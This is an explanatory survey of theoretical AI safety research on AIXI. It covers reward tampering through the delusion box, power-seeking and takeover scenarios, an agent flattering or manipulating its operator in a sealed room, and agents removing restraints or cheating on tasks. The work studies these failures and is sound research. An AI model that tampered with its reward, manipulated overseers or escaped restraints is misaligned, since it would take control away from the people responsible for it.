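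"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" suggests using negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent that wants to die would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself into a superintelligence. The paper concedes that a suicidal agent is itself a risk and that giving it a fairly safe way to end itself is a hard design problem. AIXI's growing confidence that it will survive adds another problem, since it would treat every failed attempt as evidence that it cannot die that way.

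### Goals other than reward

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace AIXI's total reward with any utility function that assigns a value to each possible history, subject to a continuity condition. They are motivated partly by Cohen and his colleagues' argument that AIXI would seek power whatever rewards its creators gave it. Letting the designer specify the goal directly might avoid this power-seeking.

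Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists under the continuity condition. Without that condition, there may be no best policy, because waiting one more step may always be better. This is why the immortal agent in Hutter's example never takes its holiday.

A general utility function also raises the question of what the missing probability means. If it means death, the designer must assign values to histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying. A program that stops printing may just be a hypothesis that makes no further predictions, in which case the missing probability represents ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter then evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that assigns the missing probability to the worst possible continuation.

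In one of their examples, the agent's choice depends on whether the end of its percepts is treated as death or as ignorance. Rewards at successive steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the percepts end before the reward arrives. Always taking action 1 is worth 1 in total. If the end is death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the safe action is better. If the end is ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, the smallest reward in this environment. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

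Interpreting the end of an agent's percepts as death or as ignorance gives the same result whenever 0 is a possible reward and none is negative, as in standard AIXI. The two interpretations differ when rewards are negative, because an agent that treats the end of its percepts as death can then prefer to die. An agent that treats it as ignorance assumes the worst continuation. Subtracting 1 from every reward also lowers that continuation by 1 per step, so the agent cannot escape the negative rewards by ending its percepts. Under the Choquet integral, adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best. This is a reason to be careful about how the mathematics treats death, but it doesn't prove that the agent is safe. Wyeth and Hutter say that nothing in their view justifies assuming the worst about what one doesn't know.

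Giving an agent a general utility function instead of rewards does not prevent tampering either. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has such a function, and it still uses the delusion box because its utility depends on its observations. To avoid this, its utility would have to depend on the world that produces those observations.

### Reasoners inside the prior

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that the universal prior is itself a source of danger. Some short programs simulate entire universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. These beings could work out that agents elsewhere rely on the universal prior, and arrange for part of their own universe to print the percepts that such an agent receives. Their program would match the data as well as a direct model of our world until, at an important moment, they changed its predictions to influence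 the agent's actions. It might also be shorter than the direct model, which has to specify where the agent's sensors are, whereas the beings can concentrate on data that important decisions depend on. The main reply is that they would have to guess which data those are, with no contact with us, and divide their efforts among all the agents they might want to influence. This requires extra bits too, and if it requires more than they save, the direct model keeps most of the weight. Nobody can calculate the programs' lengths, so the dispute remains open for the ideal agent. The argument does not depend on AIXI's goal. It requires the simulated beings to be intelligent and AIXI to have unlimited computing power, since a predictor with a tight time limit would never run their universe for long enough.

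### Proposed remedies

Cohen prefers to design an agent for which one of his assumptions fails. An agent that counts only its next few rewards has no use for a plan to take over the world. But if it counts the rewards of the next hour, and it could break the clock within an hour and a half, it might still try to prevent the hour from ending. So he combines a short horizon with a sealed room. A human operator sits in the room with the agent, reads its text and gives it rewards. Only rewards given before the operator leaves count, though the agent can still learn from all earlier sessions. It might flatter or manipulate the operator, but it gains nothing from events outside after the door opens. The design assumes that engineers can build a room that leaks no information, and it limits the agent's usefulness to what a person can understand and carry out.

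Cohen and Hutter have also studied a pessimistic agent, which takes a set of the most plausible models and judges each course of action by whichever model predicts the least reward for it. If the set is large enough, some model in it will predict low reward for anything radically new, including killing everyone, so the agent sticks to familiar actions. The mechanism resembles the dogmatic prior, except that here the designer wants the effect. This approach assumes that for every dangerous new action, some model in the set predicts a reward low enough to deter the agent, and that familiar behaviour is itself safe.

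Bill Hibbard's remedy is to define utility over the agent's model of the world rather than over its inputs. If the goal is a clean room, the agent judges each plan by whether its model predicts a clean room. It would gain nothing by fooling its own camera, because its model would still predict a dirty room. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an inaccurate one causes simpler failures than wireheading, much as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair.

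That answer leaves out a second requirement, that the designer be able to find the room in the model. AIXI's models are programs of every possible structure, and most contain nothing labelled as a room or a person. If the designer identifies the room by pointing to past camera images, the agent again has to decide whether the goal is the room or the image, and past data cannot settle the question.

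Dewey's value learner does not need its goal specified in advance. It considers many possible utility functions, weights each by how likely it is to be the right one given the evidence, and takes the action with the highest weighted average utility. It does not value a reward signal for its own sake. Suppose the agent assigns a 70% probability to a person wanting tea and 30% to their wanting coffee, and that the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Serving tea is then worth 0.7 on average. Asking first is worth nearly 1 if the question reduces utility only slightly, so the agent asks.

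Learning a utility function from evidence works only if the designer supplies a correct rule for turning that evidence into probabilities for candidate functions. The evidence also reaches the agent through its percepts. If the rule treats whatever a person says as the definition of the right goal, the agent can do better by persuading that person to want something easy. The rule has to treat the person's words as evidence about a preference that the agent's influence doesn't change, and such a rule is difficult to write.

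*Value learners & wireheading* describes a further problem with practical versions, which cannot calculate to their final horizon. A program that plays Go, for example, looks a few moves ahead and then estimates how good the position is. If a self-aware agent predicts that its later self will evaluate actions in a way it now considers wrong, it may restrict its own future options, even if that makes it play worse. Dewey's ideal agent doesn't have this motive as long as it can plan to the end of its life, but nobody can build an agent that plans that far.

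## What does AIXI miss by standing outside its world?

AIXI and its environment exchange only actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't suspect that the game is computing their thoughts. By contrast, when a program runs on a real computer, its calculations are physical events in the world it is trying to predict. Such an agent is called an embedded agent, meaning that it is part of its environment and the environment can change it.

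AIXI's equation puts the agent outside its world in two ways. The environment programs receive the agent's actions as input, so no program has to model how those actions are produced. The equation also takes a maximum over each later action, which assumes that AIXI will still be working perfectly when it chooses that action. It has no term for a future in which the agent has been damaged or replaced with another algorithm.

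AIXI's hypotheses also don't include AIXI itself. They include every environment that a program can simulate, and others whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. The universal mixture can also be approximated from below, so it is one of the hypotheses. AIXI's policy is harder to compute than the mixture, so a world containing an AIXI is not among them.

AIXI's definition does not directly describe several things that could be true of a real superintelligence. Such a system would run on hardware that can break. It might rewrite its own code, it could exist in many copies, and it might have to deal with systems as capable as itself.

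### The anvil problem

The writer Rob Bensinger and others have objected that a robot built on AIXI's principles might drop an anvil on its own computer. Suppose its best model of the world is a program that simulates a room and outputs what the robot's camera would see. If an anvil crushed the camera, the program would output a blank picture, so AIXI can foresee that accident. If the anvil crushed the computer but missed the camera, the program would still accept actions and move the simulated arm, so AIXI would expect to keep working after its computer was destroyed.

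The mixture includes programs in which all reward stops once the computer breaks. But each needs extra bits to state this as a special rule, and the agent won't survive the event that would confirm it.

A critic answered that people also do life-threatening things, and that training only has to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. Bensinger replied that the reason for a mistake matters as well as its frequency. A newborn might drop an anvil on its head because it has never seen anything dangerous happen, and more data will correct that. AIXI might do it because its prior excludes the possibility that it is made of matter. Bensinger worries that more data may never correct this error, since an agent may not converge on the truth if none of its hypotheses contain it.

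Cole Wyeth, who defends AIXI as a basis for research, answers that the agent can learn that its actuators sometimes fail. Suppose a task near a furnace gives a reward of 0.9 each time the arm carries out a command, but the arm fails to carry out 40% of commands because of the heat. The task then averages 0.54 per step, and AIXI will prefer a task elsewhere that reliably gives 0.6. It needs only a program in which heat interferes with commands, not a concept of its own body. Wyeth points out that people long survived while believing their minds were separate from their bodies. He thinks evolution compensated for the problem, for example with pain.

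This is a good reply for damage that comes in degrees. A short rule such as "the hotter the computer, the more commands fail" also covers temperatures the agent has never experienced, including fatal ones. But the agent can learn such a rule only by first surviving accidents that resemble the fatal one, and an anvil can destroy the computer the first time one falls on it.

### Agents whose code others can read

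Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, constructed a game that AIXItl can't win however long it trains. A robot named Rob carries cargo worth $1, and another named Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega is willing to swap, but it doesn't trust Rob and can't simulate him, so it looks at the first eight registers of his memory. It trades only if they hold a simple program that will obviously drop the cargo and do nothing else that turn.

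A tiny program written for this game collects the $100. If AIXItl controls Rob, it can choose only what goes into his output register. The other registers hold AIXItl itself, and none of its actions can rearrange them. Soares adds that AIXI would fail in the same way in an imaginary world where it could run.

In his second game, Omega can measure Rob's temperature, and no code is read. If Rob and Omega cooperate, each gets 2. If Omega defects, each gets 1. Rob can also exploit Omega, for 3 against 0, but he needs a long calculation to find out how. A cautious Omega defects if Rob heats up, so Rob should cooperate without doing the calculation. AIXItl runs an enormous number of programs in every cycle, so it always heats up and gets 1 instead of 2. Hutter's theorem about AIXItl's ratings doesn't help here, because it doesn't account for an environment that reacts to how the agent computes.

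Wyeth replies that AIXI is uncomputable, so it has no code to expose. The objection therefore applies to AIXItl, and another approximation might do better. He also considers such situations extremely rare and doubts that people would cope with them. For example, if a doctor would treat you only when a brain scan showed a particular pattern, you could choose what to think about, but you couldn't set individual neurons. He suggests giving an approximation of AIXI similar control over its thinking by letting it choose some of its computations as actions and observe the results.

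The first part of this reply is correct but doesn't help much, because anyone who uses AIXI as a guide to real systems cares about programs that do have code and give off heat. Wyeth's suggestion is more useful, though it amounts to widening the channel between the agent and the world, which is what Soares's games require.

Soares and Wyeth largely agree about self-modification. Soares notes that AIXI assumes it will remain AIXI, whereas a system that improved itself rapidly would have to acquire hardware, redesign itself and keep its goals stable throughout. Wyeth accepts that the original model does not cover this, but argues that an optimal agent has no need to improve. Soares answers that an agent may need to change its code for other reasons, such as making a promise that others can check.

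### Existential despair

Paul Christiano raised almost the opposite worry, that AIXI would learn too much about its hardware. Once it understood physics, it would notice that the computer in front of its camera produces exactly the actions it has been choosing. A program that simulates the computer can predict the robot's movements without reading AIXI's actions. If this program dominated the mixture, AIXI would conclude that its actions have no effect. Its choices would then depend on far-fetched hypotheses in which its actions still had some influence, and Christiano expected it to behave erratically.

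Wyeth replies that AIXI's hypotheses receive its actions as inputs and don't have to predict them. A program can copy the robot's movements from the input with a short instruction, so he thinks a physical explanation of the same movements will always be longer. His argument is convincing if the physical explanation has to be added to the program, but less so if the program already simulates the whole room in detail, including the computer. The simulation then produces the movements without extra code, while the instruction to copy them from the input has to specify where in the simulation they belong. Nobody has calculated which program would be shorter.

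He also argues that hypotheses in which actions make no difference cancel out. Suppose AIXI gives them 99% of the weight and expects 50 points from them whatever it does. In the remaining 1%, action A earns 60 points and action B earns 40. A is then worth 50.1 and B is worth 49.9, so AIXI chooses A, as it would have done without the other 99%. This shows that believing its actions almost certainly don't matter doesn't by itself make the agent erratic. It doesn't show whether the hypotheses in the last 1% are sensible.

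### Predicting actions and percepts together

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions the same way it predicts its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that print the whole history, including its actions, and it plans using the percept predictions that follow from them. People had often assumed that joint AIXI would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

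Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on perhaps the simplest possible environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule. Infinitely often, it gives the correct reward a probability below some fixed number less than 1, so the probability it gives the whole series of rewards goes to zero. If that fixed number were 0.9, a hundred such predictions would multiply the probability of the series by less than 0.00003. Standard AIXI always gives the series at least a fixed positive probability, because one of its hypotheses is the rule itself.

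The difference comes from how the two agents weight their hypotheses. In joint AIXI, a program gains weight by predicting the actions well, even if it is wrong about the rewards. No program can generate the troublesome sequence of actions, and the universal distribution never converges on the programs that get the simple rule right.

A small correction removes this failure. If joint AIXI rescales its probabilities for the next symbol to make up for programs that stop printing, it learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the actions are, provided the percepts never end. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to stochastic environments, but the question is open.

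Wyeth and Hutter's negative theorem assumes that an adversary picks the actions. In practice joint AIXI would pick them, and it might never produce the sequence that causes the problem. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it would behave well in reasonable environments, so they have shown that a guarantee is missing, not that the agent would fail.

### Two AIXIs facing each other

Suppose two AIXIs play a game repeatedly. Each is part of the other's environment, so neither has its true environment among its hypotheses. AIXI's theorem about prediction requires the true environment to be among them, so it doesn't apply here, and the two agents may never learn to predict each other.

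Adding the missing opponent to the mixture doesn't solve the problem. If the first agent adds the second one's policy to its hypotheses, its predictions change, and so does its own policy. The second agent's hypotheses don't contain this new policy. If the second agent adds it, its own policy changes too, and the first agent's hypotheses are again missing the policy its opponent uses. The agents need a class of policies that already includes the best policies for agents who draw their hypotheses from that class.

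In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed why such a class would be valuable. In their result, a player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives some positive probability to what the others really do. If every player's prior meets this condition, players in a known repeated game eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy.

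Small classes with a grain of truth are easy to find. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each is tempted to defect. One such class contains the strategies that cooperate until a set date and defect from then on, or start defecting earlier if the other player has defected. A player who believes the opponent uses a strategy in this class has a best reply that is also in the class. For large classes, later work produced mostly impossibility results. The class of all strategies does not work, because it is too large for a prior to give every strategy a positive probability.

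### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano avoided the circularity with the reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that AIQI also relies on. It answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this machine outputs 1 greater than p?" Unlike a halting oracle, it can answer them even about machines that consult it.

A machine could ask the oracle whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be false, because the machine would output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. The definition avoids this contradiction by letting the oracle answer at random when the true probability equals the threshold in the question. If the oracle says yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the random answer is allowed.

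An agent can find any other machine's probabilities by repeatedly questioning the oracle. Each answer halves the range of possible values, so ten answers narrow a probability to an interval of about 0.001. The agent never has to simulate an opponent who is simulating the agent. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If either player favoured heads, the other would exploit it, and the first would want to change. Their strategies are consistent only if both play heads half the time, which the oracle's random answers let them do.

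An AIXI whose hypotheses are machines with such an oracle can itself be one of these machines, and so can its opponents. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* uses this to construct a class containing every computable strategy and the best strategies for reasonable priors over the class. Bayesian players who know the rules of a repeated game then come close to a Nash equilibrium. If they don't know the rules, the theorem requires them to use Thompson sampling, which also makes a single agent asymptotically optimal. The probability that each player's strategy is within any chosen margin of the best reply then approaches 1 in every computable game.

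Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so an algorithm can approach these agents' behaviour through successive guesses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. But it still has unlimited time to compute, and they can't tell how it would treat the prospect of improving itself.

### Beliefs about whole universes

An AIXI with a reflective oracle can model equally capable agents, but it still keeps beliefs about its environment separate from beliefs about itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines them. Its agents' hypotheses, which it calls universes, are programs that output both the agent's actions and its percepts, as in joint AIXI. To evaluate an action, such an agent estimates what kind of universe it would be in if it took that action.

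This changes how an embedded agent treats copies of itself. Suppose it plays a single prisoner's dilemma with a near-copy. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. The agent assigns 45% probability to universes where both cooperate, 45% to universes where both defect, and 5% to each mixed outcome. If it cooperates, it should expect the copy to cooperate with probability 90%, so cooperating is worth 2.7. If it defects, it should expect the copy to defect with probability 90%, so defecting is worth 1.4. An agent that ignored the connection would put the copy's chance of cooperating at 50% either way. It would value cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3, so it would defect. With these payoffs, the embedded agent cooperates whenever it expects the copy to match its choice with a probability above 5/7.

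Philosophers disagree about whether this choice is rational. The embedded agent follows evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's choice as evidence about everything connected with it. Causal decision theory counts only the choice's effects, and the agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice. The paper doesn't settle this dispute, but it explains the agent's choice by arguing that the evidential view is more natural for an agent inside the world it models. It adds that current AI models estimate the same kind of conditional probability.

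A universal prior makes such connections likely from the start. Two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each take about 2,000 bits to describe, while two copies of one agent take 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to use the program twice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that a universal prior over universes always links the agent's policy with its environment to some degree. This could matter in practice because many AI agents may run on the same model.

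To give these agents a grain of truth, the paper extends reflective oracles to them and also introduces an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. This is a universal mixture over machines that can ask questions about the mixture's own predictions. The paper proves that it exists and that its predictions converge to the truth in every universe those machines can generate. The two constructions have different weaknesses:

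| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What agents can ask about | any machine's output | the mixture's next prediction |
| Machines that never answer | the oracle assigns them arbitrary answers | add nothing to the prediction |
| Agents' priors | can differ | must be the same |
| Planning | unlimited horizon | a limited number of steps, then an estimate |

Given a grain of truth, agents that plan without limit eventually reach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what it sees. The agents can still do badly, because an agent can be wrong about actions it never takes. The dogmatic prior is even harder to escape here, since the agent can treat deviating itself as evidence that it lives in a universe with little reward. The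 paper shows that for any deterministic policy and environment, some set of beliefs makes an embedded agent follow exactly that policy.

Agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, and rely on a prediction of their own behaviour after that, need a further assumption. Catt and colleagues conjectured this condition for Self-AIXI, but the paper reports that universal mixtures of the kind used here violate it. Agents that lengthen their planning horizon over time do not need it.

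### Which gaps remain

Theorists have made more progress on reasoning about equally powerful agents than on AIXI's other gaps. Reflective oracles resolve the question Kalai and Lehrer left open, for a class of strategies that includes all computable ones. The theory also covers an agent's reasoning about copies of itself, if one accepts evidential decision theory.

Universe programs partly account for damage to the agent's own hardware. Such a program can describe a computer that prints useless actions after an anvil hits it. An agent that predicts its own later behaviour would expect those useless actions and see a reason to avoid the anvil. But the embedded agent with an unlimited horizon ignores its self-predictions when it plans and, like AIXI, assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. Either agent would also have to learn what anvils do to computers.

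Soares's games remain difficult. An embedded agent can take into account that others predict its actions, but it still chooses only actions. It can't rearrange its registers or keep its processor cool unless a designer includes these among its actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also lists self-modification as unsolved, including how an agent could change its algorithm or goals and be sure the new version would still serve the old one's purposes. In 2012 Orseau and Ring proposed a more radical model, in which the agent is only a collection of bits in the environment's memory, open to any change. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

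No computer can run any of the repaired agents exactly, not even the limit-computable ones. Practical versions built from neural networks would probably lose the grain of truth, and nobody knows how quickly the benefits would disappear with it. The theorems about mutual prediction also assume that all the agents consult the same oracle, which in effect gives them a ready-made set of compatible predictions. Agents built separately by different developers would have no such oracle and would need another way to reach compatible predictions of one another.

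## Does an uncomputable ideal tell us about the risk from real systems?

Some conclusions about AIXI apply to real systems as reliably as Alan Turing's halting proof applies to real computers, and others don't apply at all, so it matters which conclusion is in dispute. Before anyone had built an electronic computer, Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem. His proof holds for every computer built since, but nobody could have used it to predict when computers would be built or what people would do with them.

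### Exploratory engineering

Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) argue in *Exploratory Engineering in AI* that AIXI-like models can reveal hazards before anyone builds the systems that would have them. They take the term "exploratory engineering" from Eric Drexler, who used it for studying what physical law permits but nobody can yet make. In 1959, for instance, Richard Feynman argued that the laws of physics allow all 24 volumes of the Encyclopaedia Britannica to fit on the head of a pin, and in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on a smaller area. Engineers can test or formally verify an AI system only once they have a particular system to examine, whereas an argument about every agent that maximises reward would also cover agents not yet built.

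Muehlhauser and Hibbard exclude AIXI itself because it is uncomputable, so nobody could build it. They rely on computable variants that assume the environment contains a finite amount of information, and they claim their results "don't depend on the assumption of infinite computation".

The risk shown by Ring and Orseau's delusion box does not depend on infinite computation. Their reward-seeking agent uses the box once tampering has the higher expected reward, and comparing two expected rewards takes little computation. An agent would need infinite computation only to consider every possible environment.

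The claim also holds for a less familiar result that Muehlhauser and Hibbard cite, on agents whose memory the environment can modify. In some situations, the simplest random agent can outperform the most intelligent deterministic one. Suppose a lock opens if the agent presses left and then right, but the environment erases the agent's memory after every press and the lock always looks the same. A deterministic agent presses the same button forever, however much computing power it has, while an agent that tosses a coin before each press soon opens the lock.

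But the tampering result also assumes that the agent has a hypothesis in which tampering works, finds a plan that carries it out, and chooses whichever plan has the highest expected reward. AIXI does all of this by definition, apart from the exact probability it gives the hypothesis, but a finite agent may not. According to Muehlhauser and Hibbard, Daniel Dewey showed that AIXI-like agents will generally locate and modify the parts of their environment that generate their rewards. Locating those parts is hard for a system with limited experience and a limited class of models, and proving that the calculation is finite doesn't solve that problem.

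Feynman's tiny print is physically possible, but some finite calculations are not, which weakens the comparison. AIXItl is computable, but with a program limit of 1,000 bits it needs more than 10³⁰¹ steps per cycle. Genewein and colleagues list Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation, about 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of computer, among the constraints on any superintelligence. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at that speed, would need about 10²²⁶ seconds to choose one action.

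Muehlhauser and Hibbard offer a second comparison that fits better. In 1973, Butler Lampson used theoretical models to identify the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from leaking the information it handles. Computer security researchers then worked on it. Lampson's models only had to reveal a question that people could ask about real computers, so they didn't have to be plans for building one. Researchers can use AIXI in the same way to find questions about reward tampering in real AI systems.

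### AIXI as an upper bound

AIXI has the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, so no superintelligence can exceed its average. Genewein and colleagues use this result to set an upper bound on superintelligence. The bound is mathematically secure for a fixed universal prior, but it is less informative than it sounds.

AIXI's optimality limits only an agent's average performance across all computable worlds. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a more specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but they hold that AIXI must eventually do better as the tests become broader, provided that both agents have learned from the same data. They also mention the criticism that this average isn't the relevant measure for a system that acts in our world. The criticism matters for risk because a system built with detailed knowledge of people and computer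 networks could be dangerous in our world and still do badly in most computable ones.

We also can't infer from the bound how far below AIXI a superintelligence would be. Genewein and colleagues describe a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that works perhaps ten times faster. We can't learn from the theory of AIXI how much computation such a system would need or whether today's methods could produce it.

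AIXI has been compared with thermodynamics, which doesn't provide plans for a modern combustion engine. The comparison is a good one. Under the laws of thermodynamics, an engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half of its heat into work, whatever its design. We can't tell from that limit how close a given engine will get to it or whether the engine will catch fire.

### What an inaccurate model can teach

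Cole Wyeth, one of Genewein's co-authors, defends AIXI because it is precise enough for its failures to be informative. He now accepts that many criticisms of AIXI are roughly correct, but he finds them too informal to show exactly what goes wrong. If AIXI describes superintelligence well in some settings and badly in others, finding exactly where it fails should show what a real system needs there. He compares this with computational complexity theory, where researchers often turn obstacles into theorems.

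His work with Hutter on joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions, is an example. They traced a failure to the way the agent weights its hypotheses and found a repair for deterministic environments. An informal objection could not have led to this result. So far the work has improved our understanding of ideal agents, but nobody has used it to predict the behaviour of a deployed system.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, suggest that a model used to test an argument must contain whatever the argument depends on, but can be wrong about the rest. Suppose Alice aims a rocket straight at the Moon, and Bob argues that it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A crude model can test his argument as long as the Moon moves in it and the flight takes time, but a far more detailed model can't if its Moon is stationary.

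AIXI passes this test for the argument that an agent may gain by controlling its reward signal. Its definition includes a reward signal, environments in which actions affect that signal, and a planner that would detect the benefit. It does worse on the argument that a powerful agent could remove any restraint placed on it. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that a model for that argument needs at least one of several features, such as restraints that are entirely inside the environment. AIXI's environments can contain locks and guards, but its algorithm and goal are outside the environment, so nothing in the environment can affect them.

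Adding everything that the arguments about extinction depend on also makes a model harder to analyse. Kovarik and colleagues want experts to be able to find near-optimal strategies in a model and prove that they are near-optimal, which nobody could do for a simulation of the real world. They suggest that any model detailed enough for evaluating the risk may be too complicated to analyse, in which case current scientific methods could not show whether the risk is real.

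### Are the practicalities all that matters?

Some critics think that AIXI leaves out everything difficult about intelligence. They argue that a one-line equation can describe general intelligence if computing power is unlimited, but the difficulty is in achieving it with limited resources, and AIXI's equation doesn't help with that. Developers also didn't build today's AI by approximating AIXI, so these critics see no reason why real systems should share its properties.

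The critics are largely right about capabilities. Genewein and colleagues themselves write that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems. They attribute progress to more efficient search, guided by better starting assumptions, rules of thumb and learned estimates of how good a situation is.

The objection is weaker when it comes to safety. If nobody can write down a goal that would be safe to give an agent with unlimited computing power, a faster computer won't fix the goal. Defenders of the ideal usually argue that it removes the engineering difficulties and so makes the problem of the goal easier to see. But AIXI is not simply an easier version of the practical problem, because an ideal agent also has problems of its own. For example, Paul Christiano's worry about intelligent beings inside the universal prior would not arise for a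 predictor with a tight time limit.

A more technical objection is that a theorem about AIXI doesn't automatically hold for its approximations, so each approximation needs a new proof. For example, MC-AIXI has a weaker guarantee for prediction than AIXI does.

Some of AIXI's dangers also disappear in MC-AIXI. For example, Martin and colleagues prove that an agent with only negative rewards will seek death, but their proof treats death as missing probability. MC-AIXI's context trees always give the two possible values of the next bit probabilities that add up to 1, so the agent never considers that its percepts might end. Because it also plans for a fixed number of steps, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of every plan equally and gives the agent no reason to seek death.

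This objection counts against theorems about the whole agent, but an argument that uses only a few of AIXI's properties applies to any system that has those properties.

### Grace's objection

Many arguments for AI risk assume that an advanced agent consistently maximises a utility function, which would give it a use for almost any resource. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that real systems will be like this. She points out that exact utility maximisation is computationally intractable, so every real agent falls short of it. She uses the term "pseudo-agents" for machines that push towards a goal without being utility maximisers.

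Pseudo-agents range from a thermostat to a system that upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. Grace imagines a household robot near the simple end that follows a huge number of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for a strange new way to do so. A program that tries to make Walmart profitable might plan and forecast like a good manager but never consider manipulating everybody's brains.

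She also argues that buyers may prefer such systems. If strict maximisers cause harm whenever their goals are slightly wrong, companies have a reason to choose systems that pursue goals less strictly. Similarly, employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who pursue the firm's success in unforeseen ways.

Intractability alone doesn't show that real agents will stay far from the ideal. Grace concedes that people may not be very far along this range, yet already resemble utility maximisers enough to be alarming. She says that how much consistency a disaster requires is an empirical question. Her argument is strongest against predictions that need an agent to pursue one goal relentlessly for years, such as Michael Cohen's scenario in which an agent keeps taking energy from people to protect its reward. It is much weaker against predictions that an agent will sometimes take a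 shortcut it happens to find, because a system can cheat on one task without pursuing any goal consistently.

Grace guessed in 2022 that machine learning was producing something closer to the rule-following robot than to a maximiser, but added that present systems weren't the concern. Companies have since built agents that carry out long tasks on their own. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, the best agents went from acceptably completing 2.5% of a set of freelance jobs to about 20% in a year. They have become better at pursuing a goal, but that doesn't show that they pursue the same goal in every situation.

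### How much optimisation is dangerous?

A recent theorem shows that the risk depends heavily on how strongly an agent optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy with the best expected outcome according to its objective. The objective contains only limited information about what the designer wants. The paper compares this agent with one that acts in ignorance, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The robot is useless, but it lacks the skill to do much damage.

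Under their conditions, the skilled agent does catastrophically worse than the ignorant one unless its objective contains at least this many bits of information about the designer's preferences:

$$\frac{1}{p}\,D(v\,\|\,\varepsilon)$$

Here v is the value below which Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic, and ε is roughly the value that results from optimising a goal unrelated to the designer's. D measures the difference between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and ε. The quantity p is the largest probability with which a skilled agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. A small p makes the requirement larger because the objective has to cover many alternatives in case the first safe outcome is unattainable.

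The size of the requirement depends almost entirely on numbers that nobody has measured. With v = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and p equal to one in a billion, it is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes, which would be infeasible. The theorem doesn't establish which case is realistic. Its basic version also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but people train models on examples because models can generalise. Marklund and colleagues analyse one simple form of generalisation and argue that it wouldn't help enough.

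They also prove that for any amount of information, however small, there is an objective and a limited strength of optimisation with which the agent does better than the ignorant one. This requires that some of the best ignorant policies turn out better than others. A weaker optimiser can therefore be useful with the same kind of objective that leads a perfect maximiser to catastrophe, which supports Grace's view that the degree of maximisation matters. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a model close to its original version during reinforcement learning, or by stopping the training early. But the theorem doesn't give the safe strength for any actual system, and competition may push developers past it.

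### Slowness is no protection, and no proof of danger

Perfect play in chess, like AIXI, is easy to define but impossible to carry out in practice. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, and a game may last 40 moves on each side, which gives roughly 10¹¹⁸ possible sequences. A machine that checked 10¹⁸ of them per second would need about 10¹⁰⁰ seconds to check them all. Programs that examine a tiny fraction of these sequences now beat every human player, so the impossibility of perfect play did not mean that people would always beat machines.

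AIXI requires so much computation that nobody will build a superintelligence by running its equation. A method that requires much less could still far exceed human ability while falling well short of AIXI, so AIXI's computational demands are no reason to feel safe.

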